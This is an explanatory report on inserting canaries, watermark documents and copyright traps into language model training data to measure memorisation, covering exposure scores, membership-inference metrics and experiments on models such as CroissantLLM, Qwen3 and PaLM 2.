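# Inserting canaries and watermark documents into pretraining data to measure memorisation

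## Why researchers insert text of their own into training data

A large language model learns to assign probabilities to text by training on an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. Models can later reproduce some of that writing, and have reproduced personal details, copyrighted passages and the answers to public tests. Measuring how much a model retains, and under what conditions, is hard because nobody knows exactly which texts a web corpus contains or how many copies of each. Researchers can get around this by adding their own text to the training data, recording every copy, and testing the trained model for it.

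Researchers insert several kinds of text. A canary is a synthetic record that usually contains a random secret, such as an invented account number. A data watermark is a randomly chosen mark or an invented fact added to documents so that a statistical test can later show whether a model was trained on them. Some researchers instead insert whole news passages or excerpts from old books.

"Canary" and "watermark" each have a second meaning in this field, which the experiments in this report do not concern. A canary can also be an identifier string placed in a benchmark, a standard test set for language models. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, carries a unique string in every task, which *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes as a way of detecting models trained on the test data. Developers can also search for the string and filter out the files that contain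 it, but *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this works only if they choose to look. A watermark often means a hidden signal in a model's output. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which a secret key sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and the generating program favours the green ones, so that a passage may contain 28 green words where a human writer would have used about 9.

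### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest phase of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the model in batches. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Then, in an adjustment called a training step, the training program changes the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more likely.

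The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) publishes its OLMo models with their data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by mid-training, a shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens. For the smaller and older OLMo 2 1B, mid-training took 23,852 steps, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). Each step processed 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. A 100-token canary is then one part in 21,000 of its batch, and if it occurs only once, the model trains on it directly in only one step.

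The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. Developers lower it as training goes on. In OLMo 2 1B's mid-training it falls linearly to zero, so text in the very last steps barely changes the parameters. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. With a checkpoint from before an insertion and several from after it, a researcher can track how the model memorises the inserted text and then forgets it.

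Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, comes before any of this. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that models trained on deduplicated text showed about ten times less memorisation. For Olmo 3, AI2 started from 38.7 billion web documents. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, deleting near-identical pages left 9.8 billion, and cutting repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more inside documents left 9.7 billion. AI2 then put some repetition back, with the best web pages appearing up to seven times.

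### Three things that "memorised" can mean

A researcher might put an invented sentence into the training data, such as "In 1911 the baker Tomas Wrell painted the Port Ellory lighthouse green." The researcher can then test in at least three ways whether the model retained it.

The most sensitive looks at probability. The model gives each token a probability in view of the tokens before it, and the log-likelihood of the whole text is the sum of the logarithms:

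log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A higher average log-likelihood per token means the model predicts the text better. Perplexity is e raised to minus that average, so an average of −2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, the same as an even choice among ten tokens. If the lighthouse sentence scores −3.8 per token and would have scored −4.0 without the insertion, the difference of 0.2 is the effect of training on it.

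Verbatim extraction is a stricter test. The researcher prompts the model with the beginning of the inserted text, "In 1911 the baker Tomas Wrell painted the", and checks whether the model completes it word for word. Researchers usually use a prompt of 50 tokens and check a continuation of 50, according to the survey of memorisation definitions in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024).

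The remaining test ignores the wording and asks for the fact. What colour is the Port Ellory lighthouse?

A model can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. After one exposure, it may well give the sentence a higher probability than before but still predict "house" as the most likely word after "painted the", so extraction fails. If training included many copies in identical wording, the model might complete the sentence perfectly but give the wrong name when asked who painted the lighthouse. If the copies were all paraphrases, it might answer "green" when asked the lighthouse's colour but never produce the original sentence. Satvaty and colleagues describe a more harmful case, in which a model puts a man's real phone number into a sentence that occurs nowhere in the training data, so a word-for-word test would miss it.

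A passage can be demonstrably in a model and still never appear in any number of samples that someone could realistically draw. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) calculates how probable a 50-token continuation from a book must be to rule out predictability as the explanation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold was as low as 10⁻²⁷. Over fifty tokens, that is an average probability of about 0.29 per token, which is high for a specific word in a specific place.

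### Why text already in a corpus is poor evidence

Much early work studied text already in the corpus, comparing how well the model had memorised passages that occur once, ten times and a thousand times. This takes less effort than inserting new text, but it has three problems.

Counts of how often a passage appears in a training corpus are unreliable because they can miss near-copies. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) searched SlimPajama, a public training corpus already deduplicated by document. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies that differed in about a tenth of their tokens. In their experiments, one such near-copy contributed at least 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, so a passage counted as having 1,000 copies behaves roughly like one with 2,800. In The Pile, another training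 corpus, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found in *Mosaic Memory* that almost 30% of duplicated sequences had at least one variant with four or fewer tokens changed. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), the texts with the most copies in the original corpus were still the most extractable after deduplication, probably because the procedure had missed some of the copies.

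A capable model can also continue a licence notice, a counting sequence or a common proverb correctly even if that exact string was never in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) makes this point. Cooper and colleagues found that the largest OLMo 2 model reproduced ten-token continuations of Wikipedia text from outside its training data roughly 24% as often as ones from inside it, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. Claims that a model memorised something after a single exposure deserve particular suspicion because, according to Biderman, Khan and colleagues in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), they often turn out to involve templated text that the model could reconstruct.

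The obvious remedy is to compare against text that was not in the training data. The third problem is that such text usually dates from after the developer stopped collecting data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier benchmarks, four of which separate seen from unseen text by date. One of the four compares Wikipedia material from before 2017 with material from after 2023. A reader can tell that a page about a 2023 referendum belongs to the later group without using any model. Banaei and colleagues recount that simple classifiers that never consult the language model have beaten the best reported detection methods on several of these benchmarks. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the scores of detection methods changed by as much as 0.42, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

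Careful matching reduces this. Shi and colleagues balanced quality, date and vocabulary until a classifier using only the words did no better than chance. But researchers can only match on features they have thought of, and Cooper and colleagues concede that their matching is a best effort.

### What random insertion changes

A researcher can instead write 200 texts by one procedure and flip a coin to decide whether each goes into the training data or is held out as a control. The researcher then sets how many times each inserted text is repeated, and invented text has no stray copies elsewhere. Some texts will still be easier to predict than others, but random assignment spreads them across both groups. It also prevents systematic differences in date, topic and style. The groups can still differ by chance, but a statistical test can measure how likely such a difference is.

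Zhang and colleagues show how strong the argument becomes when the insertion is a random secret. Let a news site draw a nine-digit identifier at random and publish it in an article. Later, someone ranks all one billion possible identifiers by the probability that a model gives them. If the model's training had nothing to do with the draw, the true identifier is equally likely to sit anywhere in the ranking, and so the chance that it lands in the top k is

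k / 1,000,000,000

or 1% for the top ten million. Nothing in this depends on the model, its data or how its developers trained it. (The exposure score, which later experiments use, expresses the same kind of rank in bits.)

The random choice of which text to insert must not affect the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because their publication filled the web with reviews, fan fiction and encyclopaedia entries about him. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting a random string that no human reader will quote, or by inserting text into a corpus they have already collected.

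Randomly splitting an existing corpus solves part of the problem. AI2 shuffled the 3.9 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's corpus before training, and the run in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used only the first 210 billion, which leaves a vast supply of unused text from the same distribution. The used and unused parts therefore don't differ systematically in date or topic, but a page in the unused part may have a near-copy in the used part.

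Held-out controls give a sound answer about groups of texts. For a single text they are weaker, because a high probability may still mean only that this text was easy. What helps is a counterfactual model: one trained in the same way on the same data, minus the inserted text. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, adopt this comparison as the definition of memorisation itself, following earlier work by Vitaly Feldman:

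memorisation of x = (expected performance on x after training with x) − (expected performance on x after training without x)

Suppose text A has an average log-probability of −2.0 per token under a model trained with the insertions and −2.1 under a model trained without them, while text B has −3.0 and −3.3. Judged by the first model alone, A looks better remembered, but the insertions raised A's score by only 0.1 and B's by 0.3. Suppose also that a held-out text C, in the same style but in neither model's training data, scores −2.8 without the insertions and −2.7 with them. The insertions apparently improved the first model's predictions of that style in general. If that effect is the same for all three texts, it accounts for A's whole gain and leaves B with 0.2. The strongest designs use both comparisons, because the model trained without the insertions shows how predictable each text already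 was, and the held-out text shows how much of the gain comes from learning the style.

Measuring counterfactual memorisation requires a second training run without the text in question. Strictly, it requires many more, because the definition averages over the randomness of training and one pair of models is only a single sample. The method is also unreliable for text with stray copies elsewhere in the training data. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), texts with many near-duplicates got low scores because the models trained without them had usually been trained on a near-duplicate anyway.

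### What a designer has to decide

Every experiment of this kind involves the same handful of choices.

- What kind of text to insert. Random characters make the statistics clean and resemble little that anyone wants to protect. Natural passages and invented facts are more realistic, but natural passages need a search of the corpus to make sure that they are new.
- Its length. Longer texts give steadier averages. They are also easier for deduplication to catch, since common methods delete exact repeats of 50 tokens or more; this matters for text that someone plants on the web, and not at all for text that a researcher adds after deduplication.
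- The repetition count, and whether the copies are identical or varied.
- The injection rate. A 100-token text with 1,000 copies in a run of 5.9 trillion tokens takes up less than two hundred-millionths of the data, one copy per 5.9 billion tokens. The same 1,000 copies in a run a thousandth of that size recur a thousand times as often, and the repetition count alone would hide the difference.
- Placement. Text near the end of training has had less time to fade, but it may also have met a lower learning rate. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that later text is more likely to stay, and also evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training. Position within a document or context window (the stretch of text that the model processes at once) is a further choice.
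- Controls: held-out texts, a counterfactual model, or both.
- The test. A design that looks only for verbatim extraction will report no memory in many cases where log-likelihood would have shown some.

### Reading the scores

Many of these experiments end with membership inference, deciding from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. The researcher scores each text, for instance by its log-likelihood, and checks how well the scores separate texts used in training from held-out ones. Researchers commonly use two figures to summarise this separation, and the two can disagree badly.

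The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen trained-on text scores higher than a randomly chosen held-out one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A stricter measure, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, is the share of trained-on texts that score above a threshold that only 1% of held-out texts exceed.

Two experiments can have the same AUC but different true-positive rates at the same threshold. Suppose 100 held-out texts score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, so a threshold of 99.5 flags one of them. In the first experiment, training raises the score of every trained-on text moderately, to 75.5. Each scores higher than 75 of the held-out texts, so the AUC is 0.75, but none reaches the threshold, so the true-positive rate is zero. In the second experiment, half of the trained-on texts score 150 and half score 50.5. The first half score higher than all the held-out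 texts and the second half score higher than 50 of them, which averages to the same AUC of 0.75, but the true-positive rate is 50%.

An AUC well above 0.5 is good evidence that training on a group of documents affected the model. Identifying a particular document depends on the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which takes many controls to measure. Cooper and colleagues show that N held-out texts are not enough to certify a false-positive rate below 1/(N + 1), so a 1% threshold requires at least 99. Even a test with a good true-positive rate can be wrong about most of the documents it flags in practice, when few of the candidates were in the training data. If 100 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, a test that catches half of them at a 1% false-positive rate will flag 50 correctly and 999 wrongly.

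## Random secret codes and the exposure score

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, set the pattern for canary experiments. They completed a fixed phrase, "The random number is", with nine random digits and added the sentence to the training data of a small language model. After training, they computed the probability the model assigned to the sentence with each of the billion possible numbers. In one run, the secret number, 281265017, ranked first. The second-ranked number, 281265117, differed by one digit and had about a fifteenth of the probability. The next seven were also near-misses.

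Even so, nobody would have found the secret by typing the phrase and accepting the model's suggestions, because the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0 and the secret starts with 2.

### Turning a rank into a score

Only the rough size of a rank matters much, so Carlini and colleagues put ranks on a logarithmic scale, in bits, and called the result exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

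A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, and log₂ 10,000 is 13.29. The code therefore scores 13.29 if it ranks first, 6.64 if it ranks 100th, 1 if it ranks 5,000th and 0 if it ranks last.

Exposure measures how much a model reduces the number of guesses needed to find a secret code. Guessing a four-digit code at random takes about 5,000 attempts on average, while working down the model's ranking takes as many attempts as the rank of the true code. If the true code ranks 100th, the model reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 50, or 5.64 bits. Carlini and colleagues add one bit to every score to keep the formula simple, which makes the exposure 6.64. This score also means that only 1% of the candidates are at least as probable as the true code, and each further bit halves that share.

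A model that memorised none of the codes still produces exposure scores above zero, because the true code outranks some of the alternatives by chance. Jagielski (2023) calculated in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that, over many codes, such a model gives a median score of 1 and an average of about 1.44, with a quarter of the codes scoring 2 or more. He prefers the median because a few lucky codes score very high and raise the average. An average exposure of 1.4 can therefore look like weak memorisation when there is none.

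Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated exposure from a sample. They fitted a smooth curve to the sampled candidates' log-perplexities (their log-probabilities with the sign reversed) and calculated how much of the area under the curve lay beyond the true code's value. These estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum, which is 30 for a nine-digit code. Some of their nine-digit canaries scored 35 to 38, which means the model gave the true code a much higher probability than the next most likely candidate.

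Scores from different candidate sets are not comparable. A score of 13.29 is the maximum for a four-digit code, but for a nine-digit number it corresponds to rank 100,000, far too low for anyone to extract the number. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which contained real credit card and social security numbers. Their search program recovered a social security number with an exposure of 32 but failed to recover a card number with an exposure of 36. A score of 32 is at the top of the scale for social security numbers, which have about a billion possibilities, but the top for card numbers, which have 10¹⁶, is about 53.

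### What the first experiments found

The models in *The Secret Sharer* are very small by current standards, and most are LSTMs, a type of neural network that transformers have since replaced in language modelling. The main test model predicted text one character at a time. It had about 600,000 parameters and was trained on 5 megabytes of financial news. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence to this training data, "My social security number is 078-05-1120". When they prompted the trained model with the sentence up to "078-", it generated the remaining digits.

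Small models of that period went through their data in many passes, or epochs, so they trained on a canary many times even if the corpus contained only one copy. In a run on a tenth of the corpus, exposure jumped whenever the model trained on the batch with the canary and tended to fall gradually in between. It was 3 after the first pass and 8 after the third.

Carlini and colleagues found that the model memorised a useless number while it was still learning useful things about English. To test whether training for too long caused the memorisation, they used a twentieth of the corpus, on which the model soon began to overfit: its predictions improved on the training text and got worse on new text. Exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when predictions on new text were at their best, and did not rise afterwards.

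Memorisation also varied between models that were equally good at their task. In a network of 200 units, exposure was 9.0 when each training step used 16 examples and 32.5 when it used 128, although test loss was similar. In a larger word-level model trained on Wikipedia text, inserting an eight-word canary five times made it extractable under some training settings but not under others that gave similar accuracy.

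High exposure scores matter because they indicate that a secret can be recovered from the model. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that builds the number digit by digit, always extending the most probable unfinished string. It found a fully memorised nine-digit number in about 100,000 queries, whereas exhaustive search needs a billion. Across many models, extraction always succeeded above an exposure of 33 and never below 31, close to the theoretical threshold of 30. The search requires the model's probabilities and the exact format of the secret, which a real attacker might not have.

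The largest test used Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, trained on billions of word sequences from users' messages. The canaries were five or seven words long, with one or three random words in the middle, and were inserted between 1 and 10,000 times. A canary that made up one sequence in a billion showed no measurable memorisation. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10, well below the level needed for extraction. Carlini and colleagues attributed these low scores to the large amount of other text. By contrast, an English–Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorised a canary after four copies.

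### What exposure implies for membership and privacy

Exposure is measured for a single secret, while membership inference sorts many texts into trained-on and held-out. Jagielski connects the two through the median canary. Suppose that researchers insert many four-digit codes and find a median exposure of 6.64. Half of the inserted codes have a higher probability than the median canary, and an exposure of 6.64 means that only 1% of held-out codes do. A test that flags every code above the median canary therefore catches 50% of the canaries at a 1% false-positive rate. In general, if the median exposure is E, the test catches half of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 2⁻ᴱ.

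The same figures give a limit on privacy. Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing any one training record changes the probability of any result of training by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε is a stronger promise. Under this guarantee, no membership test can have a true-positive rate more than e^ε times its false-positive rate, and so

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate) = ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

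In the example, 50% divided by 1% is 50, and ln 50 is 3.9. If the developer had promised an ε of 1, the canaries would have shown that the promise was false.

The guarantee protects one record at a time, so using eight copies of each canary reduces the bound by a factor of eight, to about 0.5. A valid bound must be lower still to allow for sampling error, because the rates are estimates from a limited number of canaries.

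A low exposure does not guarantee that a model has memorised little, because another test might find more. Carlini and colleagues trained their news model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. Exposure fell from 31 to between 1 and 3. Even with ε at a billion, which is too large for the formal guarantee to be meaningful, exposure was 2.8. Test loss in that run was 1.26, compared with 1.17 without the protection. The noise clearly suppressed this canary, although no one could have predicted that from the formal guarantee.

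### Canaries in Google's multilingual models

Google used canaries in the pretraining of a much larger model, PaLM 2, in 2023. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) describes the method most clearly, and follows the PaLM 2 design in building canaries for a web corpus of 419 languages. The designers altered real training documents at random, rather than putting a random number into a fixed phrase, so the canaries share features with ordinary text but are still outliers. *MADLAD-400* cites the PaLM 2 report as finding that repetition has a significant effect on memorisation and that languages with little training data may be more vulnerable. Its own extraction tests on ordinary training text only weakly support the second finding. Some of the smaller languages had higher extraction rates, but a language's size did not correlate strongly with its rate.

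The MADLAD-400 canaries include three types of altered real text. One type alternates chunks of 20 tokens from two documents, so most of the local wording stays intact. Another shuffles all the tokens of one document, which preserves the vocabulary but destroys the order. A third starts with 100 real tokens and continues with random ones. Each of the largest languages received about 4,000 distinct canaries, with between 1 and 100 copies of each. The smallest languages to receive any got five canary examples apiece, since a small corpus tolerates less noise. The corpus and a companion set of translations contained 1.9 million canary examples in total, including repeats, which made up about 0.0026% of the training data.

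Canaries of this kind are closer to text that people might want to protect, but they are less convenient than a random number because two interleaved documents have no short list of equally likely alternatives to rank them against. The natural test is verbatim extraction. According to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), Google dropped artificial records for this purpose in its later reports on Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, and measured how often the models reproduced sampled passages of real training data.

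Odd but readable canaries can reveal more memorisation than random strings. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails, which means they continued the finished model's training on a small specialised dataset. They used a common, efficient method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Their canaries were synthetic emails that a language model had written at a high "temperature", a setting that makes improbable words more likely. These emails gave stronger signs of memorisation than earlier designs, including strings of random tokens and canaries made of rare token pairs. The more parameters they trained, the more random the most memorable canary could be. A small update may lack the capacity to store random strings, so an audit that uses them can underestimate what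 the model retains of other text.

### When the model can copy the secret

Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI also studied fine-tuning, but they examined whether the text before a canary's secret already reveals it. Each of their training examples consists of an input and a target response. The model reads both but is trained to predict only the response.

Their simplest task was to rewrite rough emails in a formal style. The training set had 66,176 examples, made from 16,544 different emails repeated four times. The researchers replaced some of these with canaries, usually 64 different ones, each an email from an invented sender with a four-digit code in the signature. The code always appeared in the target response. The input showed it in one of four forms, given here for the code 2893:

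| Form in the input | What the model reads | Memory of the code when the input hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 2893 | None measurable |
| Binary | 00101101001101 | Intermediate |
| Fruit cipher | cherry apple kiwi cherry | Intermediate |
| Redacted | [redacted] | Strong |

In the cipher, each fruit stands for a digit. The cipher then adds the previous digit to each digit after the first and keeps only the last digit of the sum. To test memorisation, the researchers gave the trained model the email with the code hidden and ranked the true code against all 10,000 possibilities.

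At 64 copies per canary, Qwen3 models trained on redacted inputs reproduced all 64 codes exactly. Models trained on visible codes reproduced none, and their exposure stayed near the chance level of 1. They had instead learned to copy the code from the input, so when the researchers put in a different code, the model wrote the new one.

This is probably because each training step changes the parameters in proportion to the error in the model's predictions. A model that can copy the code from its input predicts it almost perfectly, which leaves little error from which to learn a link between the sender and the code. When the code is redacted from the input, the model can reduce the error only by memorising the code.

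In the encoded forms, the binary string in principle fully determines the code, but the models did not really learn to convert it. After training with 64 copies, two Qwen3 models produced the right code for all 64 binary strings from training and for none of 256 new ones. They had memorised which string goes with which code, and this mostly held when a familiar string appeared in another sender's email. A test that hides the string misses much of this memory, because the models recall the code from the encoded string and not from the sender's name.

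The contrast between redacted and visible codes also held in tasks where fine-tuning made the models much more accurate. When GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, was trained to classify bank customers' queries, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 after 16 copies with the code redacted in the input, but stayed below 1.2 after 64 copies with the code visible. Qwen3-14B, trained to answer questions about financial reports, had an exposure of 0.87 after 512 copies with the code visible. Models that read screenshots showed the same contrast between masked and legible codes.

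In the screenshot experiments, the codes came from a space of about 8.8 trillion, but the researchers ranked each one against only 19,999 others. A code could therefore rank first in that sample even if hundreds of millions of possible codes would rank above it. Ranking first also did not guarantee that a model would write the code. With 16 copies and redacted screenshots, the largest of these models ranked the true code first in 199 of 216 tests but reproduced it exactly in only 73.

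### Neighbouring canaries and timing

Researchers often measure how many copies of a canary a model needs to memorise it by inserting canaries with different repetition counts into one training run. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B, using counts of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Codes with two copies scored well above chance, and the model could reproduce many of those with four. When the researchers trained the model again with two copies of every canary, exposure was at chance.

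So canaries with two copies led to opposite conclusions, depending on the other canaries in the run. Part of the difference may come from the number of canary examples. The design implies about 1,340 in the mixed run and 128 in the two-copy run. The bank and financial tasks had the same pattern and the same confounding. In the bank task, the median exposure of canaries with four copies rose from about 4 to the maximum when other canaries in the run had up to 64 copies.

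In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two groups of 64 canaries, with eight copies of each canary, and changed only the timing of the second group. When the second group finished shortly before the first instead of shortly after, exposure rose for 86% of the first group's canaries, by a median of 4.8 bits. The model may learn something about the format from earlier canaries that makes later ones easier to store, or later canaries may overwrite earlier ones. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Familiarity with the format does not seem to be enough to raise exposure, since 512 different canaries with one copy each produced no such rise, though the researchers tried this in only one run.

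Placement mattered for a canary's own copies too. In the email task with Qwen3-1.7B, moving eight copies from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. That run kept the learning rate constant. In the bank task the researchers compared a constant rate with one that falls during training along a cosine curve, and the effect reversed. The table gives median exposure for eight copies:

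| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

Under the falling learning rate, the smaller adjustments near the end apparently outweighed the shorter time to fade. The two bank schedules also had different peak rates, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the curve's shape. The screenshot models provide better evidence because the peak rate was the same and the direction still reversed in all four models and every repetition.

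One of the screenshot models trained on each canary twice. Exposure was higher when the two copies were 125 training steps apart than when they were 16 steps apart, even with the second copy in the same part of training. With a falling learning rate, a wider gap means the model sees the first copy when the rate is higher, which may fully explain the difference.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

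Schwarzschild and colleagues make claims only about fine-tuning, and the biggest difference in pretraining affects their main result. In ordinary pretraining the model has to predict every token, so no part of the text serves only as input. A code that occurs once in a document is like the redacted code, because the model must predict it from what comes before. The model can copy the code only when it appears again within the same context window. Visible codes therefore lose most of the protection they had in fine-tuning, since the first mention still trains the model to predict the secret. Further mentions in one document probably still add less to memorisation than the same number of mentions spread over separate documents.

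Even this may not hold at the start of pretraining. A model has to learn to copy from context, and Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model with random initial parameters might memorise codes that already appear in its context.

The repetition counts do not transfer between the email task and MADLAD-400 because the injection rates differ too much. Sixty-four canaries with 16 copies each make up 1.5% of the email task's training examples, roughly 600 times the share canaries had in the MADLAD-400 data.

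The results on timing are more useful because they give a reason not to assume that a model remembers the most recent text best. Pretraining schedules usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, so a researcher who inserts canaries only near the end could badly underestimate memorisation earlier in the run.

The influence of neighbouring canaries matters when several experiments share one expensive pretraining run. Canaries make up a far smaller share of the data in pretraining, so they may influence one another less, but this needs a direct test, such as the one in the OLMo 2 run that combined ten experiments.

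## Copyright traps hidden in books

Most of the evidence on repetition and timing so far comes from fine-tuning. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) studied the full pretraining run of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code. They wanted to know whether an author could add something to a book that would later reveal whether a developer had trained a model on the book.

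Mapmakers used copyright traps in the early 20th century, printing phantom towns on their maps to catch people who copied them, as Brogan and Ralton recount in *Hidden data could reveal if an AI model was trained on copyrighted material*. A phantom town on a rival's map is plain proof of copying, but a language model may never write out the sentence an author planted, so the researcher has to check the probabilities the model assigns to it.

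Authors need traps because a model's memory of the book itself can be hard to detect. Two earlier methods, which use a model's probabilities across a whole document, had reached AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88 on other models. Meeus and colleagues tried both on CroissantLLM, with 500 untouched books from its training data and 500 held-out ones, and got 0.51 and 0.52. They attributed this to the model's small size and the large amount of data. The choice of controls may also have lowered the scores, because both groups of books were drawn at random from one collection. This rules out the systematic differences in date and style that inflated scores on several earlier benchmarks.

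### Making and placing the traps

Meeus and colleagues generated the traps with Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. Starting from an empty prompt, they drew each token from the 50 most probable and stopped at 25, 50 or 100 tokens. They varied the temperature from 0.5 to 8 to produce text ranging from bland prose to near-nonsense. They calculated each sequence's perplexity under the same model and sorted the sequences into ten bands, the lowest running from 1 to 11 and the highest from 91 to 101. A 100-token trap from the lowest band begins "A few days ago, I started a new exercise routine." One from the highest begins "Founded over seventieth FAR FAR and then over the year Fashion-Ralph".

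The researchers picked 7,500 public-domain books at random from a Project Gutenberg collection and inserted a different trap into each, at random points between words. In 6,000 books the trap was synthetic and appeared 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. In the other 1,500 it was an excerpt from the book itself, repeated 100 times. Each combination of trap length, perplexity band and repetition count was used in 50 books. CroissantLLM trained on these books twice, so a trap with 1,000 copies appeared 2,000 times during training. In *CroissantLLM*, Faysse, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) put the inserted material at 555 million tokens, less than 0.04% of the training data.

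For controls, Meeus and colleagues ran the same generator with a different random seed, collected the same number of sequences for each length and perplexity band, and kept them out of training.

The books averaged 98,000 tokens, and 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap add another 100,000, so the trap makes up about half of the modified book and recurs about every 200 tokens. CroissantLLM was trained on windows of 2,048 tokens, so a window from such a book would contain about ten copies. The model probably learned little from the later copies in a window, because it could copy them from the first, as the fine-tuned models did with visible codes. By a rough calculation for a book of average length, raising the count from 100 to 1,000 copies only doubles the number of windows that contain the trap, from about 45 to 97. Meeus and colleagues did not compare this with spreading the same copies over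 many documents, which might well have produced stronger memorisation.

### The ratio test

Raw log-likelihood favours bland traps over garbled ones, whichever of them the model trained on. The ratio test corrects for this by bringing in a second model, the reference model, that never trained on the traps:

score = loss under CroissantLLM / loss under LLaMA-2 7B

Loss here is the average log-likelihood per token with the sign reversed, so a lower score points to training.

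Suppose a bland held-out trap has a loss of 2.0 under LLaMA-2 and 2.2 under CroissantLLM, a smaller model that predicts English a little worse. The ratio of CroissantLLM's loss to LLaMA-2's is 1.1. A garbled trap has a loss of 4.5 under LLaMA-2 and would have a loss of 4.95 under CroissantLLM without training on the trap, so its ratio would also be 1.1. Training lowers CroissantLLM's loss to 4.5 and the ratio to 1.0. Judged by loss alone, the garbled trap still looks far less familiar to CroissantLLM than the bland one, at 4.5 against 2.2, but its lower ratio correctly ranks it as more familiar.

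The reference model substitutes for a counterfactual model, which would take more compute to train. It gives only a rough estimate of how hard each text is to predict without memorisation, because LLaMA-2 differs from CroissantLLM in size and training data. Even so, for 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the ratio test had an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.611 for loss alone. A third method, Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-likelihoods of only the least probable fifth of the tokens, reached 0.599.

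### Length and repetition

The table gives the AUC of the ratio test for synthetic traps.

| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Each figure compares 500 traps with 500 controls. With samples of that size, a test that cannot tell traps from controls would score between about 0.46 and 0.54 95% of the time. The figures for traps of 25 or 50 tokens with up to 100 copies all fall within this range. The 0.550 for a single copy of a 100-token trap is just above it, but ten copies did no better, so slight chance variation in the controls is a more likely explanation than memorisation of a single copy.

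Meeus and colleagues wondered whether the shorter traps had failed because the model treated text unrelated to the surrounding book as noise. They tested this with the 1,500 books that contained repeated excerpts of their own text. Excerpts of 50 tokens with 100 copies had an AUC of 0.492, no better than synthetic traps.

Scoring traps together with the text that precedes them in the book made the shorter ones easier to detect. For each trap, the researchers picked one of its positions in the book and gave the model the 100 tokens before it. The AUC for 50-token traps rose from 0.521 to 0.581 at 100 copies and from 0.627 to 0.685 at 1,000. For 25-token traps at 1,000 copies, it rose from 0.557 to 0.603. The longest traps gained nothing (0.748 without context, 0.739 with it), perhaps because their own first tokens already provide enough of a cue. The finding that 100 copies of a 50-token trap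 are undetectable therefore holds only when the trap is tested without context.

Meeus and colleagues describe the longest traps as reliably detectable, which somewhat overstates the result. The AUC for these traps is 0.748, so an author with one trap in one book who ranked it against random alternatives, as data watermarks do, would on average get a p-value of about 0.25. A publisher with hundreds of traps could make a much stronger case.

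The signal survives compression of the model. Storing each of CroissantLLM's parameters in 4 bits instead of 32, a common way to save memory, lowered the AUC only to 0.697.

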